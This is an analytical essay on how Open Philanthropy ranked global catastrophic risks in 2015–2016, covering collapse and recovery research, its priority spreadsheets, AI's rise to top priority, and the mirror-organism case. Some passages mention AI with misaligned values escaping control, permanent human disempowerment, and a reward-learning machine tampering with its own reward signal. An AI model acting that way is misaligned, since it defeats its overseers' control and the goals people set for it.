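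Finally, a disaster might delay dangerous technologies and give society time to mature. Beckstead doubted that the extra time would help much, because it is hard to prepare for something like advanced AI decades ahead, and much of the work becomes easier as the technology approaches. He thought the quality of the people and institutions in charge mattered more. The staff had tried to answer the same point about timing, as an objection to early research, in that month's AI write-up.

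He acknowledged that he had not fully explained why he thought the harms outweighed these possible benefits, and that the judgment would be hard to justify formally.

### Would the survivors die out?

Later research has strengthened Beckstead's first premise. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Rodriguez asked whether people would die out within about a generation if the world's food, water, power and other critical systems failed. She explained in an interview in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025) that she took up the question after she found extinction from a nuclear winter implausible, then realised she did not know whether a collapse might be just as bad.

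She considered three disasters of increasing severity. The first kills half the population but leaves buildings and the climate unharmed. She doubted that it would make civilisation collapse everywhere, and thought extinction exceedingly unlikely even if it did. The second kills 90%, damages infrastructure and cools the climate for up to a decade. She thought extinction very unlikely here too. The third kills 99.99%, leaving 800,000 people, and she still thought extinction fairly unlikely.

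In each case, people would live on leftover food and supplies for perhaps a year or more while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. They would also live in many separate groups, so a drought or epidemic that destroyed one might not affect the others. Rodriguez illustrated this with 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000. If each group independently had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it would be about 45%, but she found it hard to believe that groups that large would be so likely to die out.

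The assumption of independence matters a great deal, because a long nuclear winter would harm many groups at once and make the true chance of extinction higher. Rodriguez recognised this, but thought some regions would nearly always escape the worst. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places are most resilient to global catastrophes, gives her view some support. It found that no place could withstand every kind of catastrophe, but that Australia could withstand the widest range if international trade and cooperation continued.

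Estimates of how many people a lasting population needs also vary. Rodriguez used 100 to 1,000. Baum and colleagues reported estimates from 150 to 40,000, and added that a population just large enough to avoid genetic problems could still die out from disease, natural disasters or fighting. If the higher estimates are right, scattered bands would have to find one another. Rodriguez guessed that extinction becomes more likely than not at between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. A disaster would have to kill at least 99.999% of people to leave so few.

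All this supports Muehlhauser's statement as much as it supports Beckstead's first premise. Rodriguez deliberately left out the possibilities that mattered most to Beckstead, such as lasting stagnation or permanent tyranny.

### Would they rebuild?

The evidence on Beckstead's second premise is much weaker. In an unfinished draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez asked whether people reduced to hunting and gathering would regain modern technology, and put the odds between 97% and 99.99%. If she was right, *r* would be at most 3%, and in the invented example AI would remain more than twice as dangerous as pandemics.

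But the calculation mostly assumes that people will rebuild if they have enough time. Rodriguez guessed that recovery would take between 100 and 33,000 years and estimated how likely a natural disaster was to wipe people out first. The longest delay gives the lowest odds of recovery. The figures therefore cover only one of the dangers Beckstead described, a stall that leaves humanity exposed, and only for natural threats. They leave out weapons that survive the collapse and the risk that the new civilisation has worse values. Rodriguez published the draft more than two years later, warning that parts were probably wrong. She had come to think stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change might make farming difficult for a very long time.

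In *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024), Jehn used historical data to estimate how long each stage of recovery would take under good conditions. Moving from hunting and gathering to settled farming took about 2,000 years, moving from there to a complex pre-industrial society took about 2,500 years, and moving from there to industry took about 500 years. The total is roughly 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn did not give odds of completing all three stages and was unsure whether people would get beyond the second.

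Rodriguez thought people would very probably develop farming again if they lost it, because people in several regions had started farming independently after the last glacial period ended. Jehn thought the chance was low, because modern humans lived without farming for most of their history. The chance also depends heavily on the climate. Baum and colleagues suggested that perhaps only one in three warm periods between ice ages is stable enough for farming to begin, though they called the data too sparse for reliable conclusions. They also pointed out that survivors would have crops that earlier people had spent thousands of years improving, and might never lose farming.

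Industry is harder to predict because it arose only once. Some scholars think ancient Rome or Song-dynasty China came close to an industrial revolution, while others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Beckstead found the same disagreement among historians, and nobody has resolved it, so his claim that the causes of progress are poorly understood still stands.

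Survivors would have some advantages over the first industrialists. Rodriguez estimated that about 80,000 libraries stand in countries with very dry regions that a nuclear war would probably spare. Jehn noted that they could melt down metal that earlier generations had refined. But an example to copy is not always enough. Europeans lost the Roman skill of making concrete structures and did not regain it until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing.

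Coal is another uncertainty. A Happier World, a video series summarising a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, warned that 80 million survivors would struggle to industrialise if easily accessible coal ran out. Rodriguez was less worried, because a single American surface mine produced twice as much coal in 2018 as all of Great Britain did in 1850. She was much less confident that enough resources would remain to rebuild if civilisation collapsed many times.

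*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) used a computer simulation to follow ten imagined civilisations for 1,000 years. Here too, resources mattered: the results depended most on how fast the civilisations used them and how much they regained after a collapse. But the researchers chose these values to fit each civilisation's story instead of measuring them. The model also restores some resources within about a century of every collapse, so it cannot show how likely a permanent failure is.

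Research on past societies gives a more direct reason for caution. Jehn described a 2024 study by Riris and colleagues that used radiocarbon dates to track human populations over 30,000 years. Most declines lasted between 100 and 500 years, and populations that had declined more often tended to recover faster. Jehn inferred that modern civilisation might recover slowly because it has so little experience of recovering from declines. That fits Beckstead's comparison with the sapling. However, past societies recovering from local declines could often draw on their neighbours, and a global collapse might leave no neighbours to draw on.

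### What would count as recovery?

A civilisation that regains its lost technology may still not flourish. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, another essay, criticises writers on the subject for rarely defining recovery, and proposes defining it as regaining technology up to the level at which a civilisation could cause its own collapse. By that definition, people who have just recovered are in danger again. The useful question is whether they will eventually flourish, which may take several attempts.

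Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on collapse for the book *How Worlds Collapse*, made a similar point in a comment on A Happier World's summary. He thought a collapse was unlikely to lead to extinction or be permanent, though he could not rule out either. He was more concerned with which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's.

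If Belfield is right, Beckstead's second premise depends less on coal and libraries than on politics and values, for which there is the least evidence. *No Place to Hide?* offers one reason for hope. It counts democracy and low inequality among the features that make a place resilient, so the survivors might come disproportionately from open societies. But Beckstead was worried about disasters that hit open societies hardest, and whether a disaster does so depends on the particular pandemic or war.

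### The exception for AI

Beckstead thought deliberate misuse of AI that caused a Level 1 event was arguably more likely than extinction caused by a machine with the wrong goals, but he called this the most debatable of his examples. If the two are about equally likely, extinction accounts for most of the long-term danger from AI, unless civilisation would rarely recover from the misuse.

A later essay addressed to Open Philanthropy, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, put the chance of an AI catastrophe from which humanity could not recover at 11.7%, and of a recoverable one at 14.3%. These are personal estimates, but they support treating AI as an exception, since for other risks Beckstead thought lesser catastrophes were far more likely than extinction. The essay also attributed slightly more than half of the unrecoverable risk to causes other than loss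 of control, such as nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI made more likely. Reducing those dangers would be partly a job for people who work on nuclear weapons and biosecurity.

Beckstead's two levels also leave out some of the worst outcomes from AI because he defined both by the number of deaths. People might permanently lose control of their future without dying in large numbers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome and points out that it could happen even if civilisation were able to recover from a collapse. Disempowerment without mass deaths would be neither a Level 1 nor a Level 2 event, but it would do the kind of lasting harm that Beckstead wanted to prevent.

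## How was AI weighed against the other risks?

Open Philanthropy compared AI with the other risks in two public spreadsheets of its priorities in 2015. In both, the staff rated the danger from AI as high as that from pandemics and biological weapons. AI still began the year in the second tier because the staff did not know whether a donor could spend money well on it. By September it was one of two causes for which they were trying out or seeking a full-time specialist, and in 2016 it ranked first.

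The first sheet accompanied the March 2015 update and was public by 11 March, when a reader asked about its wording. The second sheet cites Beckstead's 13 August post, which defined Level 1 and Level 2 events. Open Philanthropy announced an updated sheet on 17 September, along with a copy that highlighted every changed cell, so the staff finished the second sheet within about five weeks of Beckstead's post.

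Neither sheet committed Open Philanthropy to spending any money. Karnofsky (2015) wrote in *Open Philanthropy Project* that the staff wanted to find strong opportunities in high-priority causes, so a second-rank cause could overtake a first-rank one if a better opportunity arose there.

### What the staff rated

Each sheet had 14 rows. Most covered a single danger, but a few covered protections, such as disaster shelters, or work that might reduce several risks at once. In March the staff gave nearly every row a priority from 1 to 5 and a goal, such as making a hire. They then gave summary ratings of the size of the risk relative to the others, the quality of the opportunities for a philanthropist to reduce it, and the need for a full-time specialist. They called the ratings of risk and opportunity "informal". Other columns described the worst scenarios and listed useful work that nobody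 was funding.

The risk rating corresponded to importance. The rating for opportunities combined tractability and crowdedness, so a cause could score badly because little would help or because other funders were already paying for the work that would. The rating for the need for a specialist was mainly about how the staff would have to work. The staff rated this need as high for both nuclear weapons and climate change, but made neither a priority.

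| Cause | Priority in March | Status in September | Risk | Opportunities | Need for a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1 | Searching for a full-time specialist | High | Relatively strong | Very high |
| AI | 2 | Trial hire for a full-time role | High | March: highly uncertain. September: highly uncertain, but credible ones exist | March: low. September: medium |
| Geoengineering | 2 | Unlikely to be a priority soon | Medium-high | Possibly very strong | Medium |
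| Geomagnetic storms | 2 | Unlikely to be a priority soon | Medium-low | Relatively strong | Very low |
| Nuclear weapons | 3 | Unlikely to be a priority soon | Medium-high | Not many suitable ones left | High |
| Asteroids | 5 | Unlikely to be a priority soon | Low | Moderate | Not rated |

AI is the only cause in the table whose ratings changed. Elsewhere in the sheet, the staff lowered their risk rating for atomically precise manufacturing from medium to medium-low and added provisional ratings for engineered microorganisms, which had none in March. The priorities changed much more than the ratings. Five causes shared the top two ranks in March, but by September the staff expected to work on only two of them.

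### AI compared with biosecurity

The summary rated the risk "High" for both biosecurity and AI, but the March sheet's finer detail slightly favoured biosecurity. The staff thought a major natural pandemic was more than 50% likely within 100 years. They called a synthetic pandemic "quite plausible" and an extremely powerful AI with the wrong values "plausible", though they described both as highly uncertain. They did not define these phrases, so the difference in wording is weak evidence. The risk of a natural pandemic is a firmer difference between the causes, because history contains many pandemics and no AI catastrophes.

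AI and biosecurity differed more in what a donor could do. For biosecurity, the staff could list disease surveillance, new drugs and vaccines, better response plans and tighter control of risky research, and they had found many gaps despite heavy government spending. For AI, they wrote only that the room for more funding was uncertain because a major donor, Elon Musk, had just arrived, and they referred readers to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for possible research topics. They listed their goal for AI as "Monitoring cause; unsure of crowdedness".

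The staff also saw little need for an AI specialist in March, because the field was too small to keep one busy. A small field is hard to rate because it suggests both that other funders have neglected the problem, which is a reason to fund it, and that few people are ready to use a grant. Geoengineering was a small field too, yet the staff called its opportunities "possibly very strong" and saw a medium need for a specialist. They probably rated AI lower because of Musk's $10 million, which might have been enough to pay for everything worth doing in the field.

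By September the staff had helped run FLI's grant competition and seen more good proposals than Musk's gift could support. They now described specific work that a donor could fund, including technical research on making advanced AI reliable and research on law, ethics, economics and policy. They had also changed their minds about the field, and wrote that interest in AI risk and the number of projects were growing, and that the cause might therefore need a full-time specialist. The staff had begun working with a contractor, Daniel Dewey, on a deeper investigation.

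In March the staff counted the field's growth against AI because they feared that the field had become crowded, but in September they counted it in AI's favour. These views are consistent if the number of people who could use a grant grew faster than the money available to them, and the competition was some evidence that it did. The staff had become confident that good projects existed, but were much less confident that they could identify them. They kept the words "highly uncertain" in AI's rating and added that the credible opportunities were "difficult to evaluate".

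This learning took some time away from biosecurity. Open Philanthropy called its progress that summer "suboptimal in hindsight", because the staff could have spent less time on the AI grant, still recommended it, and got further with the search for a biosecurity specialist. Biosecurity was the higher priority throughout those months, but AI got the attention because it had a competition with a deadline.

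### Did the ratings determine the ranking?

The staff did not calculate the priorities from the ratings. They rated the opportunities in asteroids as better than those in nuclear weapons but ranked asteroids two places lower. They rated the opportunities in antibiotic resistance as "relatively strong", the same as in biosecurity, but ranked it last, tied with asteroids, because they rated its risk as low.

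The ranking of volcanoes doesn't fit a formula that gave more weight to risk than to opportunity, though those two cases alone would. The staff rated the risks from volcanoes and antibiotic resistance as low, and saw few suitable opportunities for reducing the risk from volcanoes. Yet they made volcanoes a fourth priority and antibiotic resistance, which had better opportunities, a fifth. No formula based on the ratings of risk and opportunity could produce that order unless better opportunities counted against a cause. Nuclear weapons and climate change also had identical ratings in all three summary columns, but nuclear weapons ranked third and climate change fourth.

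The rest of the sheet suggests some reasons. The staff were moderately uncertain about how often very large eruptions happen, and they knew of very little funding for work on volcanoes. Antibiotic resistance already had a reasonable amount of funding, and they found it hard to picture how it could cause a global catastrophe. They still knew of possible gaps in work on nuclear weapons, such as policy work outside the United States, and planned to watch for an outstanding opportunity there, but had no such plan for climate change.

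This fits the approach Karnofsky described in 2014, of looking for causes that stood out instead of adding up scores. It let the staff use information that didn't fit into three short phrases, but it also means outsiders can't work out what would have changed the order. If the staff had found AI's opportunities "relatively strong" in March, AI might have tied with biosecurity for first place, or biosecurity might have stayed ahead because it had a greater need for a specialist.

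### How likely was "plausible"?

In March the staff described a "highest-damage" and a "high-damage" scenario for most risks, and used a short phrase to say how likely each was over the next 100 years. The phrases ranged from "extremely unlikely", for an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across, to "very likely". The staff gave numbers for only two phrases, "relatively likely" (more than 20%) and "very likely" (more than 50%), and gave no number for the AI scenarios.

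The staff also described some scenarios as "somewhat conjunctive", which Karnofsky explained to a reader meant that they required more than one fairly specific event to happen together. The worst scenario for geomagnetic storms, for instance, required an extreme storm, a long blackout across a continent, and a war or similar upheaval as a result. If each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all three would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Karnofsky said that for the most uncertain risks, counting such events was "most of what we have to go on" for judging which were more likely.

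However, the count depends on how one describes the scenario. The staff applied the label to the worst scenarios for storms, geoengineering and climate change, but not to "extremely powerful artificial-intelligence agent with misaligned values". That scenario also requires several things to happen. Someone has to build a machine with very broad abilities, it has to act as an agent, its goals have to be wrong, and people have to fail to stop it. The staff discussed most of these conditions in their August write-up. If they had listed them separately in March, they might have given AI the same label as geoengineering. A synthetic pandemic also takes several steps, since someone has to make the pathogen and then release it. This problem therefore did not favour AI over biosecurity, though it may have favoured both over the other risks.

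Another weakness was that the scenarios differed greatly in severity. The staff called the climatic effects of warming or geoengineering "very likely", but those effects might fall far short of a global catastrophe. A separate column was supposed to correct for this by giving the likelihood and size of a global catastrophe if the scenario happened. But nearly every entry in that column repeats the likelihood of the scenario in similar words. The entry for the 10-kilometre asteroid is "extremely unlikely, with relatively high certainty". An asteroid of that size killed the dinosaurs, so the staff cannot have meant that the impact would probably do little harm, and they seem to have given the likelihood of the impact again.

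### What the Level 1 and Level 2 ratings added

In September the staff replaced all these phrases with two ratings for each risk, one for a Level 1 event (mass death) and one for a Level 2 event (extinction).

| Cause | Level 1 event | Level 2 event |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | High | High |
| AI | High | High |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Medium |
| Geoengineering | Medium-high | Medium |
| Food security | Medium-low | Medium |
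| Geomagnetic storms | Medium-low | Low |
| Asteroids | Low | Low |

Readers could now compare every risk by the same outcomes. AI and biosecurity had the highest rating at both levels, so they would stay at the top whether a funder wanted to prevent only extinction or lesser catastrophes as well. Nuclear weapons matched them at Level 1 but were rated lower at Level 2, because the staff found it hard to see how even an extreme war could lead directly to extinction. The priority of nuclear weapons therefore depended a good deal on whether Beckstead was right that lesser catastrophes threaten the long-term future about as much as extinction does.

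The ratings compare causes within a column, so reading across a row can be misleading. Food security has a higher rating for Level 2 than for Level 1, although anything that kills everyone also kills hundreds of millions. The staff must have meant that a collapse of agriculture ranked higher among the possible causes of extinction than among the possible causes of mass death. Likewise, AI's two "High" ratings do not mean that the staff thought extinction was as likely as a smaller disaster.

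They also explained each rating in a sentence or so, which makes their reasoning much easier to check, though some of it is incomplete. They rated AI "High" for Level 1 because such an event would probably follow from either of their scenarios, but added that the likelihood of those scenarios was hard to assess. Similarly, they wrote that mass death would be quite likely in an all-out nuclear war, but didn't say how likely such a war was.

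For Level 2, the staff justified their ratings of both AI and biosecurity by saying that the worst scenario was "one of the easiest ways to imagine" human extinction. But people can easily imagine very improbable things. The staff rated asteroids "Low" because their probability was "quantifiably" low, whereas they had no figures for AI and engineered pandemics and judged them by how readily they could describe a path to disaster. That may have been the best they could do, but it is a different test from the one they applied to asteroids. The new ratings also dropped the few percentages in the March sheet and no longer specified a period of 100 years.

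### First place in 2016

In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky (2016) announced on 29 April that AI would be a major priority for the year. Dewey, by then an employee, would work on it full time, and Karnofsky and Beckstead would each spend significant time on it. Karnofsky expected this to have "major opportunity costs", because he and Beckstead would do less work on choosing causes and comparing grants.

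AI came first in senior staff time but not necessarily in money. Karnofsky hoped to recommend at least $10 million in biosecurity grants over the next year, and set no such target for AI. Open Philanthropy had also just found a biosecurity specialist, so work on biosecurity continued despite the new focus on AI. Karnofsky did not plan to prioritize any of the other global catastrophic risks, though he left room for occasional grants.

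Karnofsky made the full case for AI in a later post that year. His argument for its importance relied on his forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, which he had explained in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He thought a catastrophic accident with such a system was likely enough to matter, given the stakes, though not very likely overall, because he expected people to take precautions. He also worried about deliberate misuse.

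The doubt in March 2015 about whether AI risk was neglected had largely gone. Musk's work on AI risk now centred on OpenAI, a new AI company, then a non-profit, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size who was concentrating on the risks. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He had thought transformative AI would probably be so different from current systems that early technical work would be irrelevant. He now gave this argument less weight, partly because the technology might come sooner and partly because researchers had described to him specific problems they could start on. One was how to ensure that a machine that learns from rewards doesn't tamper with its own reward signal.

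He judged the stakes of AI "qualitatively higher" than those of Open Philanthropy's causes in US policy. He also wrote that he could think of no other development as likely to transform the world so much, so soon, with such a wide gap between the best and worst outcomes. He did not directly compare AI with biosecurity, the cause it was overtaking, and the post has no table like the one from the year before.

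### What moved AI up?

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016), Karnofsky wrote that he had gone from sceptic to advocate on AI risk, and that this was "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on it. He gave a longer account in a document that Open Philanthropy summarised on its blog. Besides the reception of *Superintelligence* and the conference in Puerto Rico, he described two broader changes in his outlook.

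Many people in the effective altruism movement, which aims to do as much good as possible, had worried about AI for years. Karnofsky had found them interesting but unreliable, because they reached strange conclusions by short chains of logic and he saw few practical achievements to suggest that their judgment was good. By 2016 he thought they had noticed an important problem early. He had also found that other causes they favoured, including biosecurity and farm animal welfare, looked promising when his staff investigated them.

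The other concerned how people achieve anything useful. In 2007 Karnofsky had distrusted any plan that did not let people try something, see the result and adjust, and work on a distant danger from AI offered almost no chance to do that. He became less strict after studying the history of philanthropy and science, where more successes than he expected had come mainly from reasoning. For example, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used simple arguments to reach conclusions that many people found repugnant, and Karnofsky thought a remarkable number of them, such as equal rights for women, now looked far-sighted.

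New evidence about the danger itself played a fairly small part. The clearest example came from what Karnofsky learned about deep learning and about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. He had once expected people to build AI as a tool whose workings they could inspect, but he came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools and that their workings would be hard to understand. This was a direct reason to think the danger greater. Most of his other evidence was about the experts' silence and only removed a reason for dismissing the danger.

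The new field explains AI's rise between March and September 2015 much better. The staff rated the risk "High" both times, but they changed their view of the opportunities and of the need for a specialist. Without the conference, Musk's gift and the grant competition, AI might well have stayed a cause to monitor. Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* describes the write-up published that August as a "first brief look at the area". So the staff were preparing to hire for a cause they had formally studied only at a shallow level, though they had followed the arguments for years.

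The last step, raising AI from a full-time cause to the top priority, depended most on Karnofsky's own judgment. He wrote that if he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, he would still have made AI a focus area but would not have ranked it so highly. Technical advisers helped him with the forecast, but he acknowledged that his view was highly debatable and that he could not publish all the important information behind it.

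He tried to test his views on people who might reject them. Around the time of the decision, he and his colleagues asked to speak with 35 AI researchers, looking especially for sceptics, and spoke to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, and most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive but had not thought much about the risks. A few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. The conversations made the staff only slightly more positive, which seems about right given that some of the most likely critics were missing.

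Karnofsky also worried about an "echo chamber" in which his closest advisers and the effective altruism movement reinforced his opinion. This was a reasonable worry, because the two people who joined him on the cause had spent years among those most concerned about it. Beckstead had come from the Future of Humanity Institute, and Dewey had worked both there and at FLI. They knew the subject better than almost anyone else he could have chosen, but they were also unlikely to conclude that it didn't matter.

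A different leader might have decided otherwise. Berger, for example, was inclined in 2014 to defer to the majority of AI researchers. Open Philanthropy accepted that its decisions depended on individuals, and had designed its process to give great weight to the views of its leaders and programme officers. Karnofsky wrote that some readers who shared his old outlook might find no reason in his account to abandon it, and that he would not necessarily consider them unreasonable.

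## What could the method settle, and what could it not?

Open Philanthropy's staff could learn from a few conversations who was paying for work on a risk, whether experts disagreed about it, and whether any organisation was ready to use a grant. Conversations were not enough to establish how likely an unprecedented disaster was, or whether work done decades in advance would help prevent it. The staff admitted this in several write-ups, but still had to choose what to work on.

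### What can an expert know?

Experts know about funding first-hand. A programme officer can say which foundations fund a field, and anyone can check the answer against published budgets. But no expert has seen an engineered disease spread around the world or a machine escape human control. Experts' opinions about the odds of such events are better informed than most people's, though experts face the same shortage of evidence.

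When the staff paused their study of geoengineering in 2013, they had a good idea of who funded the field and where its experts disagreed. GiveWell thought a funder would probably need "true subject-matter expertise" to answer the harder question of whether more discussion of geoengineering would do more good than harm.

Some conclusions combined solid facts with guesses. In 2013 or early 2014, GiveWell paid Beckstead to find out whether better disaster shelters would help humanity recover from a catastrophe. GiveWell's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* (2014) accepted his pessimistic answer for two reasons. First, many shelters already existed. Several governments had bunkers, and one private builder claimed to have built more than 1,000 shelters with room for over 10,000 people. The count was useful, even though governments kept the details secret and the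 builder was describing its own business. Second, the staff found it hard to imagine a threat that would kill everyone except a few people in a bunker. The only likely example was an engineered pandemic, and there seemed to be better ways to deal with one. The second reason is weaker because it depends on how well the staff could imagine disasters that had never happened.

In its 2014 overview of global catastrophic risks, GiveWell wrote that it had no strong understanding of how extra funding would reduce the risks, or of what existing organisations had achieved. The staff made a similar admission about early research in their 2015 write-up on AI. By 2016, according to GiveWell, they had put "substantial work" into building a thorough picture of the researchers, funders and institutions relevant to AI risk. They therefore had a good idea of who was working on the problem when they put AI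 first, but its likelihood was still a matter of judgment.

### Few advisers, with similar backgrounds

The staff had even fewer advisers on how the risks compared than on each risk separately. An astronomer who can explain asteroids may know nothing about pandemics. Berger wrote in June 2014 that most people who thought about all the risks together seemed to be connected to the effective altruism community, and that Open Philanthropy also had strong ties to it. The staff had published notes of conversations with only two such people, Shulman and Baum. Berger called the investigations "far from comprehensive", said the staff had "low confidence" in their ranking, and planned to look for more critical views.

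How much more interviews would have helped depends on whether experts make the same mistakes. Suppose that each expert's estimate of a risk has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. If the staff average the estimates of *n* experts, the variance of the error is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), going from 3 interviews to 30 reduces the typical error (the square root of the variance) by about two-thirds. If ρ is 0.5, the same increase reduces it by only about 12%.

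Advisers' mistakes about who funds a field are probably close to independent, because a grant that one adviser has forgotten may pay another's salary. Advisers probably share more of their mistakes about the chance of an AI catastrophe, especially if they have read the same books and talk to one another. Extra conversations were therefore most useful for questions the staff could already answer fairly well. For the other questions, finding advisers who thought differently would have helped more.

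GiveWell defended its medium-depth studies by saying that they only had to show whether a cause deserved a specialist, who would then talk to many more people. This is a good answer for causes that got a specialist. Yassif, for example, could correct the staff's mistakes about biosecurity. But a cause that the staff wrongly rejected would get no specialist, so the mistake could last for years.

### Ratings that nobody can score

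In March 2015 the staff called a disaster caused by a powerful AI with the wrong values "plausible". They will not have been wrong whether or not the disaster ever happens, and the same is true of most of the ratings in both sheets.

Berger described even his guess of 1% or more for the leading causes as very difficult to quantify. Baum also warned that probabilities for these risks are hard to estimate, according to notes of the October 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013). Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, had given humanity a 50% chance of surviving the century, but Baum thought the figure depended on many details that nobody understood well. Baum and two colleagues had modeled the chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia in detail, and their estimates for a single year still varied enormously.

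Uncertainty is a reason to give a wide range of probabilities, and the staff could have given one. Readers would have learned much more from "between 0.1% and 10% this century" than from "plausible". They could also have compared the risk directly with that of geomagnetic storms, for which Roodman gave both an estimate and an interval.

The staff could also have tested their judgment by predicting things that would be settled soon, such as whether another large foundation would enter biosecurity within two years. They came close to doing this when they gave themselves a "moderate" chance of nearing a big bet within six months. If they had attached percentages to a few dozen such predictions, they could have found out whether they tended to be overconfident. Good results would not have proved that they could judge the odds of extinction, but bad results would have given them reason to doubt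 it.

### Funding changes quickly

Crowdedness was the easiest of the three criteria to check, but the answers went out of date fastest. Musk's gift quickly increased funding for AI safety, and the MacArthur Foundation's later exit quickly reduced it for nuclear security.

The staff sometimes tried to predict such changes. Berger, for instance, expected others to do more about antibiotic resistance as it became a more urgent public health problem, which was a reason for Open Philanthropy to stay out.

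A funder can reasonably stick with its choices for several years, because specialists and grantees need stability. But by September the sheet described all twelve rows other than biosecurity and AI as unlikely to be near-term priorities, so the staff had little reason to keep checking who was funding those areas. A recount every few years would have taken little time, since Berger corrected his total for geoengineering in only four days.

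### Deciding before publishing

Open Philanthropy named AI as a priority in March 2015 but did not publish detailed reasons until August, after it had agreed to fund AI research. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), also published that August, refers readers to the March announcement for AI's status as a priority.

The write-up was also less thorough than the staff had promised. In the September sheet, they gave a medium-depth investigation as the goal for AI and said a medium-depth write-up would follow, but the only one published that year, in August, was shallow. It carried GiveWell's standard warning that the subject was one "we have not previously examined", although the staff had been discussing AI for years.

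GiveWell never published some of its reasoning. In the write-up, it said that nobody had a clear way to build an advanced AI agent that avoided all the problems described there, and that machine learning had made much more progress with knowledge than with values. It added in a footnote that its reasoning for both claims "cannot be easily summarized" and came from reading and many informal conversations, so readers who doubted the claims had little to check.

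In 2016 GiveWell called AI a larger "bet" than its other focus areas that year. It defended the bet by arguing that the sooner the staff fully understood the subject, the sooner they could make informed grants. This is a good reason to start work before the case is complete. The staff had learned things from helping to run the grant competition that they would not have learned from another month of writing.

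But publishing also helped the staff find their mistakes, as it had with nuclear security and geoengineering. When staff decide before they publish, such corrections come too late to influence the decision.

### The case of mirror organisms

The September 2015 sheet had a row for environmental risks from engineered microorganisms, covering three technologies, including mirror organisms. The staff had not finished their investigation, but thought they would probably conclude that the risk was low and that a donor could do little about it. They promised a short write-up. Mirror bacteria have since alarmed many of the scientists who know most about them, and the funder is now worried about them too.

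They had interviewed several people that spring. Open Philanthropy (2015) published notes of a conversation with Allison Snow of Ohio State University about worst cases and how ecologists could help with safety. Two weeks later Beckstead spoke to Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at Harvard. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kevin Esvelt, March 31, 2015* (2015) lists four of Esvelt's concerns in order of severity, with diseases of people and crops first and mirror organisms tied for last with another kind of altered microbe. Esvelt thought that scientists could easily contain both, and that nobody could make a mirror organism for at least ten years.

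The staff's provisional rating was a fair reflection of this advice. They do not seem to have published the promised write-up.

In December 2024 Esvelt and 37 other scientists gave a very different assessment in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They warned that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and they could not rule out deadly infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species. They also rejected the argument that had reassured Esvelt in 2015, because built-in safeguards could fail through evolution or human error, laboratories have accidents, and other people could make versions without safeguards. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts. They wanted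 research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful in medicine, to continue.

Open Philanthropy helped bring about this warning, though accounts differ on who first raised the question. According to The New York Times (2024), Esvelt took his concerns to Open Philanthropy's biosecurity staff. Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, wrote that someone in the biosecurity group had suggested looking into mirror life, and that Open Philanthropy began supporting Esvelt's research on this and other biosecurity issues in 2019. Both accounts may be true, since Esvelt could have followed up on the suggestion and then reported his concerns to the staff.

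Open Philanthropy then brought scientists trying to build mirror cells together with experts on immunity, plants and evolution. They spent weeks looking for a flaw in the argument and found none, and Kate Adamala and her colleagues gave up their own work on mirror cells. Open Philanthropy also supported the 299-page report behind the article. According to a forum post, *Technical report on mirror bacteria*, Open Philanthropy later joined the Sloan Foundation and others in backing a fund for further discussion of the risks. Coefficient Giving's *Request for proposals biosecurity* now invites projects on the governance of technologies such as mirror life.

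A few more phone calls in 2015 would probably not have changed the staff's minds, because experts shared their mistake. Most of the 38 scientists wrote that they too had been sceptical at first. The staff might have done better by reading, since in conversation they may not hear about an old warning that the field has forgotten. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* describes a warning in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life". But nobody produced a full analysis until 2024.

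The staff were better at judging what a donor could do than at judging the danger. The September sheet's list of useful work that nobody was funding included meetings to analyse the risks of these technologies and develop safety guidelines. Open Philanthropy later paid for something very similar.

The delay may not have done much harm. In 2015 Esvelt thought mirror organisms were at least ten years away, and in 2024 Adamala and colleagues thought they were probably still at least a decade away. But in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells, and an earlier warning might have prevented that grant. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) noted in July that mirror life was still hypothetical. So nobody can yet show that the "low" rating was wrong, but it was too confident for a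 danger that no one had studied carefully.

### Would an integrated study have done better?

Baum proposed a slower approach at almost the same time as Open Philanthropy made its choice. *What Are the Best Ways to Prevent Global Catastrophe?* (Baum 2015) appeared on 26 February, about two weeks before the first sheet became public, and described a plan to study all the global catastrophic risks together in three steps. Researchers would first estimate how likely and severe each risk was, and how the risks affected one another. They would then estimate how much each possible action would reduce the risk, and at what cost. Finally, they would compare these actions with what others were already doing.

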